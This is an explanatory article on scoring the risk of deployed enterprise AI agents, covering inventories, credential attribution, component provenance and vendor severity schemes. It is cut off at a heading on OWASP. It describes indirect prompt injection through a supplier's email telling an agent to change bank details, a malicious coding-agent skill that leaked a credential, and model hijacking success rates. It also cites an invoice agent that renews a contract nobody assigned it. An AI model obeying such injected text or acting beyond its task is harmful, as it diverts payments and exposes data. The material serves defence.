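# Risk scores for deployed AI agents: combining logs, permissions, behaviour and model origin without flooding analysts with alerts

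## What an agent risk score is for

An agent risk score is a number, or a level such as low, medium, high or critical, that ranks an AI agent by how much attention it needs from a company's security team. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence. Companies use agents to answer customers, change software, manage servers and process invoices, and these agents work with real credentials on real systems. Security products base the score on telemetry, which is the records systems produce of events such as sign-ins, tool calls and prompts, and on each agent's settings, especially the list of what it may access.

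### What a deployed agent does

An invented company with 2,000 agents serves as an example here, and all figures about it are illustrative. One of its agents works in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up their invoices in the finance system and can submit payments.

*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from OpenAI, which sells agents, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle almost the same job. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices odd details, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. The program applies fixed rules very fast and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

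The company wants that adaptability, but it also creates risk. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would have escalated the decision, and an ordinary program would have stopped. A valid credential does not authorise everything it makes possible, so a security team cannot conclude from a permitted payment in the log that the agent stayed within its task.

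### How an agent gets its access

An agent needs some kind of account before it can access anything. Microsoft describes the main arrangements, and warns against some of them, in its documentation for Entra, its system for managing accounts and sign-ins.

An agent can act with permissions delegated by the user who signs in and makes a request. In an example from Microsoft's guidance on access patterns, a support agent of this kind reads only the tickets that its user is allowed to read.

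An agent can also have its own identity and run in the background with nobody signed in, as the accounts-payable agent does. In Microsoft's design, such an identity holds no credentials. It authenticates with tokens that come from a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for every agent created from it. Policies on the blueprint apply to all of those agents, which saves work but also means that a mistake in one blueprint can weaken all of them. An agent that needs a mailbox gets a user account paired with its identity. The accounts-payable agent has one so that suppliers can write to it.

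The older arrangement is the service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft advises against using its version, the service principal, for agents because nobody is required to take responsibility for the agent and the audit log has no entries specific to agents. Ordinary employee accounts are also a poor fit because access policies for humans work poorly on agents, compromised accounts become harder to detect, and routine clean-ups can remove an agent's access by mistake. However, Microsoft's guidance on access patterns still lists service principals as an option, and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by a seller of identity software, describes companies that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions.

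The type of account matters for scoring because it affects attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which person behind it, caused a logged event. If three agents share one service account, an analyst can trace a payment to the account but not to a particular agent. Attribution also has to identify someone who can act on the event. Microsoft separates an agent's owner, who handles the technical side, from its sponsor, who answers for it to the business. For the accounts-payable agent, the owner might be an engineer in finance IT and the sponsor the head of accounts payable.

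### Why a company has to rank its agents

If a reviewer needs half an hour to check one agent's permissions, owner and recent activity, checking 2,000 agents takes 1,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks for one person. By the end, many of the agents checked in the first weeks will have new tools or instructions.

Microsoft's fleet is far larger, with hundreds of thousands of agents running internally, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). An earlier Microsoft post gave the number as more than 100,000. At half an hour each, even 200,000 agents would take 100,000 hours, or roughly fifty years of one person's work. Microsoft's administrators therefore use rules, scripts and bulk actions to prioritise agents by their permissions, usage and connectors (links to other systems). They also watch for agents that spread quickly,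 which may be a sign of business value or of a new risk. One agent, Cowork, became the company's most widely used within weeks.

It is harder to tell how typical this is of other companies. Microsoft reports that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents, based on its own telemetry on agents that customers built with two Microsoft tools and used in November 2025. Because the figure is a share of companies, it doesn't show how many agents each one has. Many organisations struggle to answer basic questions about their own agents, including how many are running, who owns them and what data they touch, according to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026).

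Surveys agree that organisations are having incidents with AI agents but differ widely on how many are affected. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 65% of respondents had seen at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey puts the share at 47%, while Economist Enterprise (2026) reports that 98% of organisations have had a "disruptive" incident. A security company was involved in each survey. Token Security paid for the one with the 65% figure and helped to write its questions, as Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses; Zenity (2026) was the partner for the 47% figure, and Rubrik supported the research behind the 98%. The figures probably differ because the surveys used different samples and different ideas of what an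 incident is. The surveys are decent evidence that security staff are worried and that companies have agents missing from their lists, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often agents cause harm.

### Three questions behind one number

A single score can blur three things that a security team needs to know: what an agent could do, what it has done, and whether someone should act now. What it could do depends on its permissions and tools, and stays the same until someone changes them. What it has done is recorded in the logs and can change by the minute. Whether someone should act depends on both of these and on other facts, such as whether a payment has already left the bank and whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent.

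Suppose an accounts-payable agent scores 80 out of 100 because it can move money, though it has behaved normally for a year. A meeting-notes agent with very little access also scores 80, because last night it sent forty files to an unknown address outside the company. An analyst who sees only "80" cannot tell that the meeting-notes agent needs stopping tonight, while the accounts-payable agent needs a permissions review some time this month. Blending permissions and behaviour into one score can also hide a lasting danger, because a few quiet weeks may lower the accounts-payable agent's score without reducing its ability to send money to the wrong place.

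Some vendors keep the evidence separate, at least in their product features. Microsoft describes posture management separately from threat detection. Posture management looks for misconfigured agents and for paths an attacker could take from an agent to critical systems, while threat detection looks for suspicious activity. To decide which deployments need attention first, OpenAI's guide recommends looking at the blast radius, or how much damage an agent could do with the access it holds, after allowing for the controls that limit it. For an incident already under way, the guide also considers the completed effect, or what actually changed. By that measure, a payment that went through differs from one that an approval step blocked, even if the agent tried to do the same thing both times.

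A risk score is therefore best used to rank agents, so that analysts spend their limited time on the right ones first. A person who has seen the evidence should decide whether to suspend the accounts-payable agent, because doing so would stop the company paying its suppliers.

### The vocabulary, on one agent

A posture finding is a weakness in an agent's configuration that is visible before the agent does anything. For example, the accounts-payable agent may be able to edit suppliers' bank details as well as submit payments, although its task requires only submitting payments. Anyone who reads its permissions can see this on the day it goes live. The company may also find a weakness in the agent's provenance, meaning where its model, tools and other components come from and whether anyone can verify their origin. One example is an invoice-reading tool from a public repository with no known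 maintainer.

A runtime detection is a suspicious event seen while the agent is working. For example, an agent receives an email requesting a change to a supplier's bank account, edits the record and, eleven minutes later, submits a payment to the new account. Correlation joins separate events and findings that belong to the same agent, user or attack. Here it would put the email, the edit, the payment and the agent's excessive permission into one case for one analyst.

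Many runtime detections compare activity with a baseline, a model of what is normal for an agent or user. The accounts-payable agent normally submits about 40 payments a day, nearly all to bank accounts that have been on file for months. One day it submits 130, which triggers an alert. The payments are for ordinary invoices due at the end of the quarter, so the alert is a false positive, an alert on something harmless.

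Two measures describe how good the alerts are. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real attack or failure. Recall is the share of real attacks or failures that produce an alert. Suppose that in a month of 20 working days the company gets 400 alerts about its agents, including the one about the diverted payment. Four of them point to real problems, and a fifth real problem produces no alert. Precision is then 4 out of 400, or 1%, and recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. A seller who quoted only the 80% would be accurate but would leave out that 396 of the 400 alerts were false.

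The other 396 alerts are false positives, just under 20 a day. If each takes a quarter of an hour to check, they use up about five hours of an analyst's day. The company has decided that it can afford this and no more, which makes 20 false positives a day its alert budget. The budget forces triage: deciding which alerts to investigate, in what order, and which to close. It also gives some protection against alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows when analysts receive more alerts than they can usefully examine. An analyst who has opened sixty harmless alerts about new bank details may close the sixty-first on its title alone, and that one is the fraud. (Real problems are so rare among so many events that collecting more data can make this worse.)

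The analyst needs an actionable signal, meaning a finding with enough evidence, a responsible owner and an available response. For the diverted payment, that would be an alert sent to the head of accounts payable while the bank can still recall the money, with the supplier's email, the edited record and the payment reference attached.

### From watching people and machines to watching agents

Most of these ideas are older than AI agents. Intrusion detection systems of the 1990s and early 2000s compared network traffic with rules and known attacks. According to TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM*, they produced many false positives and could not connect events across systems. The industry responded with security information and event management (SIEM), software that gathers logs from many systems and raises alerts based on them. The research firm Gartner coined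 the name in 2005. According to IBM's *What is security information and event management (SIEM)?*, the first SIEM products were log management tools, and behaviour analytics came later.

That addition is called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that learns normal behaviour and scores deviations from it. Gartner coined this term too, in 2015. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* explains that earlier products followed only users, and that UEBA added "entities", meaning servers, routers and connected devices. The risk score for agents comes fairly directly from UEBA. Splunk, a log-analysis company, describes a score that adds up many risk signals for each user or entity and compares each with its peers. Its description covers users, devices and other entities but does not mention scoring AI agents.

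Other sellers explicitly extended behaviour analytics to agents in 2025 and 2026. Exabeam (2026), another log-analysis company, dates its first behaviour analytics for agents to September 2025, through a link to what is now Google's Gemini Enterprise. In January 2026 it added a timeline for investigations and a view of security posture. It says it was the first to do this, but the only source for that claim is the company itself. In April it extended its monitoring to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, partly because companies could not see how employees were using AI assistants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). Monitoring how employees use assistants is a somewhat different problem from monitoring an agent that pays invoices by itself, though Exabeam uses the same product name for both.

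Microsoft unveiled Agent 365 in November 2025 as an administrative dashboard for tracking all the agents on a company's network, including those employees had built without approval (Axios, *Microsoft debuts Agent 365 to manage the AI agent flood*, 2025). It put the product on general sale in May 2026 and extended its existing identity, data protection and threat detection tools to agents (Microsoft, 2026). Governments were writing guidance over the same months. In February, staff of the US standards agency NIST issued a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance with American and allied partners that names privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks (CISA, 2026).

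The sellers fall roughly into identity companies such as Okta, log-analysis companies such as Splunk and Exabeam, and agent-security companies such as Zenity. Microsoft sells in all three markets. The data each company started with probably shapes its scores. Identity companies have good records of who is allowed to access what, and log-analysis companies have good records of what happened, so two products could rank the same 2,000 agents quite differently without either being faulty.

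The vendors' documents are good evidence of what a product does, including which data it takes in, what it looks for and where the score appears, but poor evidence of how well it works. Exabeam's announcement gives no precision or recall figures. Splunk promises less alert fatigue without measuring it, and mentions customers who caught real insider threats without saying how many harmless alerts those customers had to open. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft has acknowledged the risk signals in Agent 365 are still evolving, and the people it quotes on how much time the product saves are Microsoft staff.

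## Listing the agents, their models and the events that belong to each

A company can rank only the agents it knows about, and a wrong entry in its list of agents can do nearly as much harm as a missing one. For example, if the list omits an accounts-payable agent's permission to edit suppliers' bank details, any score based on the list will reflect only the agent's ability to submit payments.

### Building the inventory

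No company starts with a complete list of its agents. The identity directory lists registered agents. An AI gateway, a server through which a company routes its requests to model providers, shows which applications call models. Network logs show programs that contact a provider without going through the gateway, and the platforms where employees build agents keep their own lists. Security staff merge these sources, remove duplicates and look for an owner for anything that appears in the traffic but not in the directory. In the invented company, the directory might list 1,750 agents, the gateway 150 more and the network logs another 100.

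Datadog, which sells monitoring software, inventoried its own agents. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe finding agents and other applications that sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. An inventory based only on gateway traffic would have missed them. Datadog staff found them with a product the company sells, and don't say how many there were.

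They also compared that product's records with what Datadog's catalogue held on each agent, and concluded that the model was only part of what an inventory needs. An agent's responses also depend on its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) and the software framework around it. Its tools and connected services determine what it can reach. Datadog now treats its inventory as an AI bill of materials, a list of an AI system's components modelled on software companies' lists of the code libraries in their products. At a minimum, it lists the owner, the exact model, the tools, the services within reach and the origin of each component. An entry for the accounts-payable agent might look like this.

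| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and sponsor | An engineer in finance IT; the head of accounts payable | To know who can fix the agent and who can decide to stop it |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and submit payments | To spot permissions the job doesn't require |
| Model | Provider, model name, exact version, where it runs | Test results apply to one version |
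| Instructions and framework | Version of the system prompt; name and version of the framework | To explain a change in behaviour after an edit |
| Tools | Mail reader, invoice reader, supplier lookup, bank-detail editor, payment submission | To know what the agent can do |
| Credentials | Mailbox account, API key, service account | To connect log entries to the agent |
| Reachable services | Mail, outside invoice-reading service, finance system | To estimate the blast radius |
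| Component origin | Invoice reader from a public repository, no known maintainer | To find affected agents after a compromise |

An agent's purpose would be hard to leave out of the inventory, even though it is not on Datadog's minimum list, because nobody can tell whether a permission is excessive without a written description of the agent's job.

An unknown credential should be listed as "unknown", because a blank is easy to read as "none". Lakera, which sells security for AI agents, explains in its *Agent Risk Assessment* documentation that some platforms expose less detail than others, and that its product then shows what it could not assess.

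The model field is hard to keep correct because organisations use several models and keep old ones in service. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (69% in the company's press release) use three or more models, and the share using more than six nearly doubled in a year. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations still ran GPT-4o and 19% ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same shares as for much newer models. GPT-4o was the most common model in the request records, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT.

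These figures come from Datadog's customers, who lean towards cloud services and pay to monitor their models, so they probably overstate how many models an average company runs. They also count models per organisation, not per agent. Still, the same prompt and tools can produce different results on different models, so an analyst can't tell which test results apply from an entry that reads only "OpenAI" or "Claude".

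In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, of LiteLLM, a software package that sits between applications and model providers. A list of models alone would have been little help, because no model or provider was at fault. Levine and colleagues point out that a company could have found the applications that depended on those versions if its bill of materials had included the package and its version. The company would still have had to check whether the malicious code ran.

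### One payment, three actors

Analysts need the credentials in the inventory most when they have to work out who did something. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads its mail with a user token, a temporary pass for its mailbox account. It calls the outside invoice-reading service with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. It uses a service account in the finance system, because that system is older than the company's agent identities. The diverted payment then leaves four log entries.

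| Time | System | Actor in the log | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Mail | Mailbox account "ap-agent" | Opens a supplier's message |
| 09:03 | Invoice reader | API key ending in 4471 | Extracts the invoice and new bank details |
| 09:04 | Finance | Service account "svc-finance-02" | Changes the supplier's bank account |
| 09:15 | Finance | Service account "svc-finance-02" | Submits a payment to the new account |

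When one agent uses several accounts or keys, software that tracks each of them separately may see only ordinary work. Exabeam's white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics* describes an agent that appears as an API key in a code repository, a service account in a database and an email address. Exabeam admits that its detection engine treats these as separate entities and cannot reliably link them without more context.

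An analyst can try to match the entries by time. Suppose two other programs share the service account and each submits 40 payments over an eight-hour day. Together they submit one every six minutes on average. If the analyst has to allow three minutes either side of an event, the window will typically contain one unrelated payment. An analyst can resolve that ambiguity when investigating a single event, but doing so for a whole day's log is not feasible.

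With a trace identifier, analysts don't have to guess which log entries belong to the same run. When the supplier's email arrives, the software running the agent creates a random string and attaches it to every call in that run. Each system writes the string into its log, so a search for it returns all four entries in order. Exabeam can use session, conversation and request identifiers this way if a platform supplies them, but a company has to add the code itself for agents it has built. The method fails at any system that discards the string. If the old finance system has no field for it, the agent's trace can store the payment reference that the finance system returned, and the analyst can use that reference to match the entries.

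The agent could also use its own identity everywhere, such as one from Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. It would then appear under the same name in the mail log and the finance log. However, the accounts-payable agent submits about 40 payments a day under that name, so only the trace connects this payment to this email. The outside invoice reader may also accept only API keys, in which case the inventory must record which agent holds which key.

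Attribution should also include the person or event that started the work. Levine and colleagues recommend a trace that separately records who initiated the work, which agent requested the action and which account the receiving service authenticated. Without this, a log may show that an engineer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent was using it.

Datadog's researchers found cases in which even the prompts would mislead an investigator. Settings inside a software project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer had typed anything, so later records might attribute the code's actions to the developer. The researchers also reproduced an attack that used a malicious "skill", an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code. The skill sent a GitHub credential to the attacker while Claude Code was still preparing text for the model.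 The model then refused to run the skill, so a log of prompts and responses would have made it look as if the attack had failed.

### What Exabeam sees in its three tiers

How an agent is built determines how much of this information an outside product can reconstruct. Exabeam sorts agents into three tiers by how far they reach into company systems and how independently they work.

| Tier | Exabeam's examples | What the logs show | Main weakness |
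|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | A user's prompts, token use and tool calls | Detail varies by platform |
| 2: semi-autonomous agents | Claude Code, custom agents, workflow tools | Calls spread over several credentials | No single actor to follow |
| 3: digital workers | OpenClaw, Devin | Sign-ins and actions under one user identity | Depends on the agent using that identity everywhere |

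In tier 1, Exabeam mostly watches the employee for changes such as a jump in the number of prompts or in token use (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). OpenAI's compliance interface for ChatGPT supplies the user's email address and ID with each conversation, so it is easy to link the conversation to an employee. Google's Gemini Enterprise does not consistently supply the user's identity by default, at least through the message feed Exabeam reads.

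Tier 2 is the hardest. The accounts-payable agent belongs there, even though it has a mailbox, because it also uses a key and a service account. Exabeam can flag unusual activity on any one of these credentials. It is developing software libraries that would record an agent's prompts, tool calls and credentials and tag them with the agent's identity, but even these would not fully link the credentials to one agent. Exabeam says that problem is still being researched.

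Exabeam claims complete coverage for tier 3, because it can apply all of its existing rules for human users. It therefore says the most effective arrangement is to enrol agents as formal users in the company directory. This is in tension with Microsoft's warning against ordinary employee accounts for agents. Exabeam's advice suits a product that already profiles users, and Exabeam is still working on ways to distinguish human from agent activity. A dedicated agent identity seems the better choice where the monitoring software can read it, because it also gives the agent a consistent name but doesn't make it look like an employee.

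The product collects five broad kinds of log:

- audit logs from cloud platforms, such as AWS CloudTrail, which record access to resources
- identity logs from systems such as Okta, which record sign-ins and the use of credentials
- logs from AI platforms, which can include conversations and tool calls
- logs from web and API gateways, which record keys and patterns of requests
- logs from business applications

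Exabeam converts the logs to a common format before comparing them. For the diverted payment, the identity log would show the mailbox sign-in, a gateway log might show the API key, and only the finance application's log would show the changed bank account. A company that doesn't collect the finance log would miss the most important event, even if it collected all the others.

Exabeam acknowledges gaps in what it can monitor. It monitors agents built in Copilot Studio but only part of what Copilot itself does, because Copilot has no interface that reports all of its activity. Models that a company runs on its own machines produce few logs, and in-house systems that search company documents often need custom work to monitor. An agent on an isolated network may leave no trace.

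Some of these gaps may have narrowed since the white paper was written. It is undated, but it mentions detections that Exabeam introduced in the first quarter of 2026 and describes Entra Agent ID as a preview that should improve the view of Microsoft's agents. Microsoft has since put Agent 365, which includes Entra Agent ID, on general sale. That should help with naming agents, but an agent's identity doesn't show everything Copilot did. Exabeam announced in April that it was extending its monitoring to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, but support for a platform can mean very different amounts of detail. A buyer can check this in an afternoon by running a harmless test on each platform and seeing whether the log includes the user's name, the agent's name and the tool call. The gap for agents with several credentials is less likely to close by itself, because it comes from how companies connect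 their systems.

### Short-lived and unregistered agents

Exabeam usually needs about 14 days of activity to build a baseline of an agent's behaviour, but an agent created for one task may last only hours. Rules that depend on a baseline never run for such an agent, though rules that need no history still apply. Exabeam calls this a limitation of every method that relies on past behaviour.

Short-lived agents are easier to track if the inventory lists what they have in common. Suppose the finance department starts a new reconciliation agent for each of 300 suppliers at the end of the quarter. Separate entries would be of little use because the agents will be gone by evening, so the company can list their shared template once, with its model, tools and owner. Each run then gets an identifier that points back to the template, which lets analysts compare it with earlier runs. This works only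 if the runs are alike, which is less certain when each agent chooses its own steps.

Unregistered agents, often called shadow agents, raise problems of both detection and ownership. Microsoft has added a network tool that looks for unapproved AI services, but network monitoring may not distinguish an agent from a developer when the agent calls an approved provider with that developer's credentials. Lakera treats shadow agents, and any agent without a clear owner in the organisation, as governance risks. That seems right, because an analyst who finds such an agent has nobody to ask what it is for and may break something important by stopping it.

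### Where the components come from

A bill of materials also records who published each component, whether the publisher signed it, where it runs and which version is in use.

The technical evidence consists mainly of hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a secret key held by the publisher. If both check out, someone with the key signed the file and nobody has altered it since. These checks don't show whether the publisher trained the model on tampered data, whether the key was stolen, or whether the model will obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious versions were on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, under the package's real name, so an entry that read "LiteLLM, from PyPI" would have looked normal.

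Hosting determines which of these checks a company can make. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the company can compute the hashes itself and run the model on its own servers. If it uses a model through a provider's service, it doesn't have the files and has to rely on the provider's version label. Some labels always point to the newest version, so the model behind the accounts-payable agent could change without anyone in finance IT touching it. Hosting also determines who receives the data. Invoices sent to DeepSeek's own service go to a Chinese company, but a business that runs the same model on its own servers can keep them in-house.

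Tools from other organisations can also change without notice. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol. Lakera reports unofficial or unverified servers, servers whose public code contains vulnerabilities or suspicious signs, and components of unknown origin. A clean check may go out of date, because the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without the customer installing anything. The inventory should therefore record when someone last checked each server.

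Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory have tried to replace such paperwork with evidence that a machine can check. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on their three pilot studies. They began with a long questionnaire about a model's data, training and use, and found that many answers relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. Filling it in by hand for many models would also have been unsustainable. They then tried the questionnaire on the laboratory's internal AI platform and concluded that a list of components doesn't show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

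Their third attempt, the AI Risk Scanning framework, has 41 fields in five categories: the model's identity and integrity, the safety of its file format, its structure and any add-ons, the results of tests on the running model, and published evaluations. Automated scans fill in much of the evidence. In a trial on a compressed version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner accepted an intact file and rejected one in which the researchers had changed a single byte. It also blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The trial tested only one file of each kind, but the checks are simple and there is little reason to doubt them.

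The tests of the running model are much weaker. One checked for contamination, meaning that the model had been trained on certain texts, by measuring the probability the model assigned to them. Nathanson and colleagues scored the test by its AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a contaminated text above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in the control. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean texts by mistake, the test caught 50% in the contaminated condition but also 27% in the control, where guessing would give about 5%. The sample was only 30, which probably explains the odd control result. The researchers recommend using these tests to decide what to examine further, not to certify a model.

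The framework doesn't cover agents, tools or connections to other systems, so a company could use it to approve the model inside the accounts-payable agent without checking the invoice reader from the unknown maintainer. Nathanson and colleagues argue that a single risk score for a model is misleading, because the same weakness matters more in some uses than in others. When they compared their fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, two standard formats for bills of materials, neither format had a proper place for file-loading checks or for tests of the running model. A company that wants to keep this evidence may have to store it separately.

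### How much the choice of model matters

Finding out how a model behaves requires attacking it. The attack that matters most for the accounts-payable agent is indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a supplier's email might contain an instruction to replace the bank details on file.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login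 credentials.

That is a large difference, but CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio, not the two rates. Twelve times could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and a company would treat those very differently. The announcement is also plainly political. It quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That is a good reason to want confirmation from another source, though it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

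CAISI's later work complicates the national contrast. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined another Chinese model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers used four malicious tasks and delivered attacks by all three routes. For each combination of task and route, they used one set of scenarios to choose the strongest of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

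CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs. The American models also had their makers' additional safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models had only their own training. CAISI sensibly chose this setup because it matches how companies would deploy the models, but it means the test compared products rather than models alone. CAISI also ran the open-weight models on its own servers and warns that the developers' services might give different results.

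The new attacks matter because a model that resists old ones may still be vulnerable. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once CAISI wrote attacks for the new version. Not every official evaluation covers hijacking. CAISI tested the capability and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, and CAISI (2026) tested the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but neither evaluation gives a hijacking rate.

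The largest comparison, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both American models. More capable models were not reliably safer.

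There are reasons to treat this ranking as approximate. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people probably had a large influence on the results. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. Several co-authors work for companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, though the competition hid the models' names from participants. Attackers could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike a stranger writing to the accounts-payable agent.

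One result still supports a real difference between models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This pattern would be surprising if the ranking reflected only where participants had spent their effort. The ranked models are now old, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

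Versions from one company can differ as much as models from different countries. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with an agent's task, with no defences in place, and obtained these success rates:

| Model | Developer's country | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | China | 12.9% |
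| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 11.1% |

Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 nearly halved the rate, and two of the three Chinese models did better than Sonnet 4. DeepSeek's model came last, as CAISI's results suggested, but its rate was about twice the best model's, not twelve times. The two tests used different attacks and different versions, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a ratio from one test shouldn't go straight into a risk score.

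Other benchmarks show even wider gaps between models. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks on model-generated compliance documents succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, so its size and age may explain more of the gap than its maker does. Success rates also depend on how outcomes are judged. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.6% when a language model judged them and 15.4% under a set of fixed checks.

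The tests are good evidence that the model changes an agent's risk, but only weak evidence for any particular multiplier. Country of origin is a poor substitute for testing the exact version. Repeated attempts reduce the advantage of a better model. If each attempt were independent and succeeded at the competition's rates, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against the strongest model and 59% against the weakest. After a hundred attempts, the chance against the strongest would be 39%. Changing the model behind the accounts-payable agent could therefore provide a good deal of protection, but removing the agent's permission to edit bank details would block this way of diverting a payment whichever model it used.

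## Scoring what an agent is allowed to do

A score based only on an agent's settings is ready the day the agent goes live, and it works even for agents too short-lived to have a baseline. It can't show whether anyone has misused the agent, and it is only as accurate as the inventory.

Scorers that rate an agent by what it is allowed to do look at much the same properties. Permissions and tools determine what the agent can read and change. Autonomy is how much it can do before a person looks at the result, so an approval step lowers it. A leak is worse if the agent's data is more sensitive, and where its components came from affects how far the company can trust them. The scorers combine these properties differently, and sometimes one puts an agent in the highest-risk group while another puts the same agent in the lowest.

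### Severity levels with stated reasons

Lakera rates each agent Critical, High, Medium or Low and shows which risks led to the rating. It judges every risk by four factors: how much damage it could do, what else would have to be true before an attacker could use it, whether a control such as authentication or human approval still blocks it, and how certain the finding is. A risk is Critical if the path to a loss is complete, and High if a single condition removes a control or puts an untrusted component in the agent's path. It is Medium if an attacker would need something else as well, and Low is mostly for housekeeping.

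Several of these findings would apply to the accounts-payable agent. It acts without human approval and takes input from strangers' emails, and Lakera rates each of those conditions High. Its tools can write to other systems, which is Medium. Lakera raises the rating for certain combinations of findings rather than adding them all together. The main combination, which it calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to confidential data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out of the company. The accounts-payable agent reads bank details, opens suppliers' emails and sends invoices to an outside service with no known maintainer, so it would probably be rated Critical.

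That rating would be right for the risk of data leaving the company, which the trifecta describes. The danger in the example is different. To divert a payment, an attacker needs the agent to edit bank details and then submit payments, and a product can raise the rating for such a combination only if someone has written it into the product's rules.

Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Recommendations*, the documentation for a product that scans companies' agent platforms, takes a simpler approach by giving each type of finding a fixed severity. For example, an agent with write permissions but no audit log is rated High because nobody could trace what it did. Several of the findings overlap with Lakera's but have different severity levels.

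| Condition | Lakera | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | High | Critical |
| More permissions than the job requires | Medium | High |
| Inactive agent | Low | Medium |

Palo Alto Networks' rating is one level higher each time. This seems to be mainly because Lakera deliberately keeps Critical rare, whereas Palo Alto Networks uses it for any risk that could lead to a catastrophe such as a large data breach. Neither choice is wrong, but if a company switched from Lakera to Palo Alto Networks, its agents' risk ratings could rise overnight even though the agents hadn't changed.

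One level can also cover very different problems. Palo Alto Networks rates an agent with too many permissions as High, but also an expired password that stops the scanner from connecting to a platform. It gives the same rating to agents that use their own account instead of the permissions of the person using them, because that person might reach data they couldn't otherwise open. It recommends switching to delegated permissions, which makes little sense for the accounts-payable agent, since it runs with nobody signed in. Another High finding, a malicious prompt from a user, comes from 30 days of chat transcripts, not from settings. An analyst will usually learn more from the reason printed beside the level than from the level.

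### OWASP's formula for a flaw in an agent

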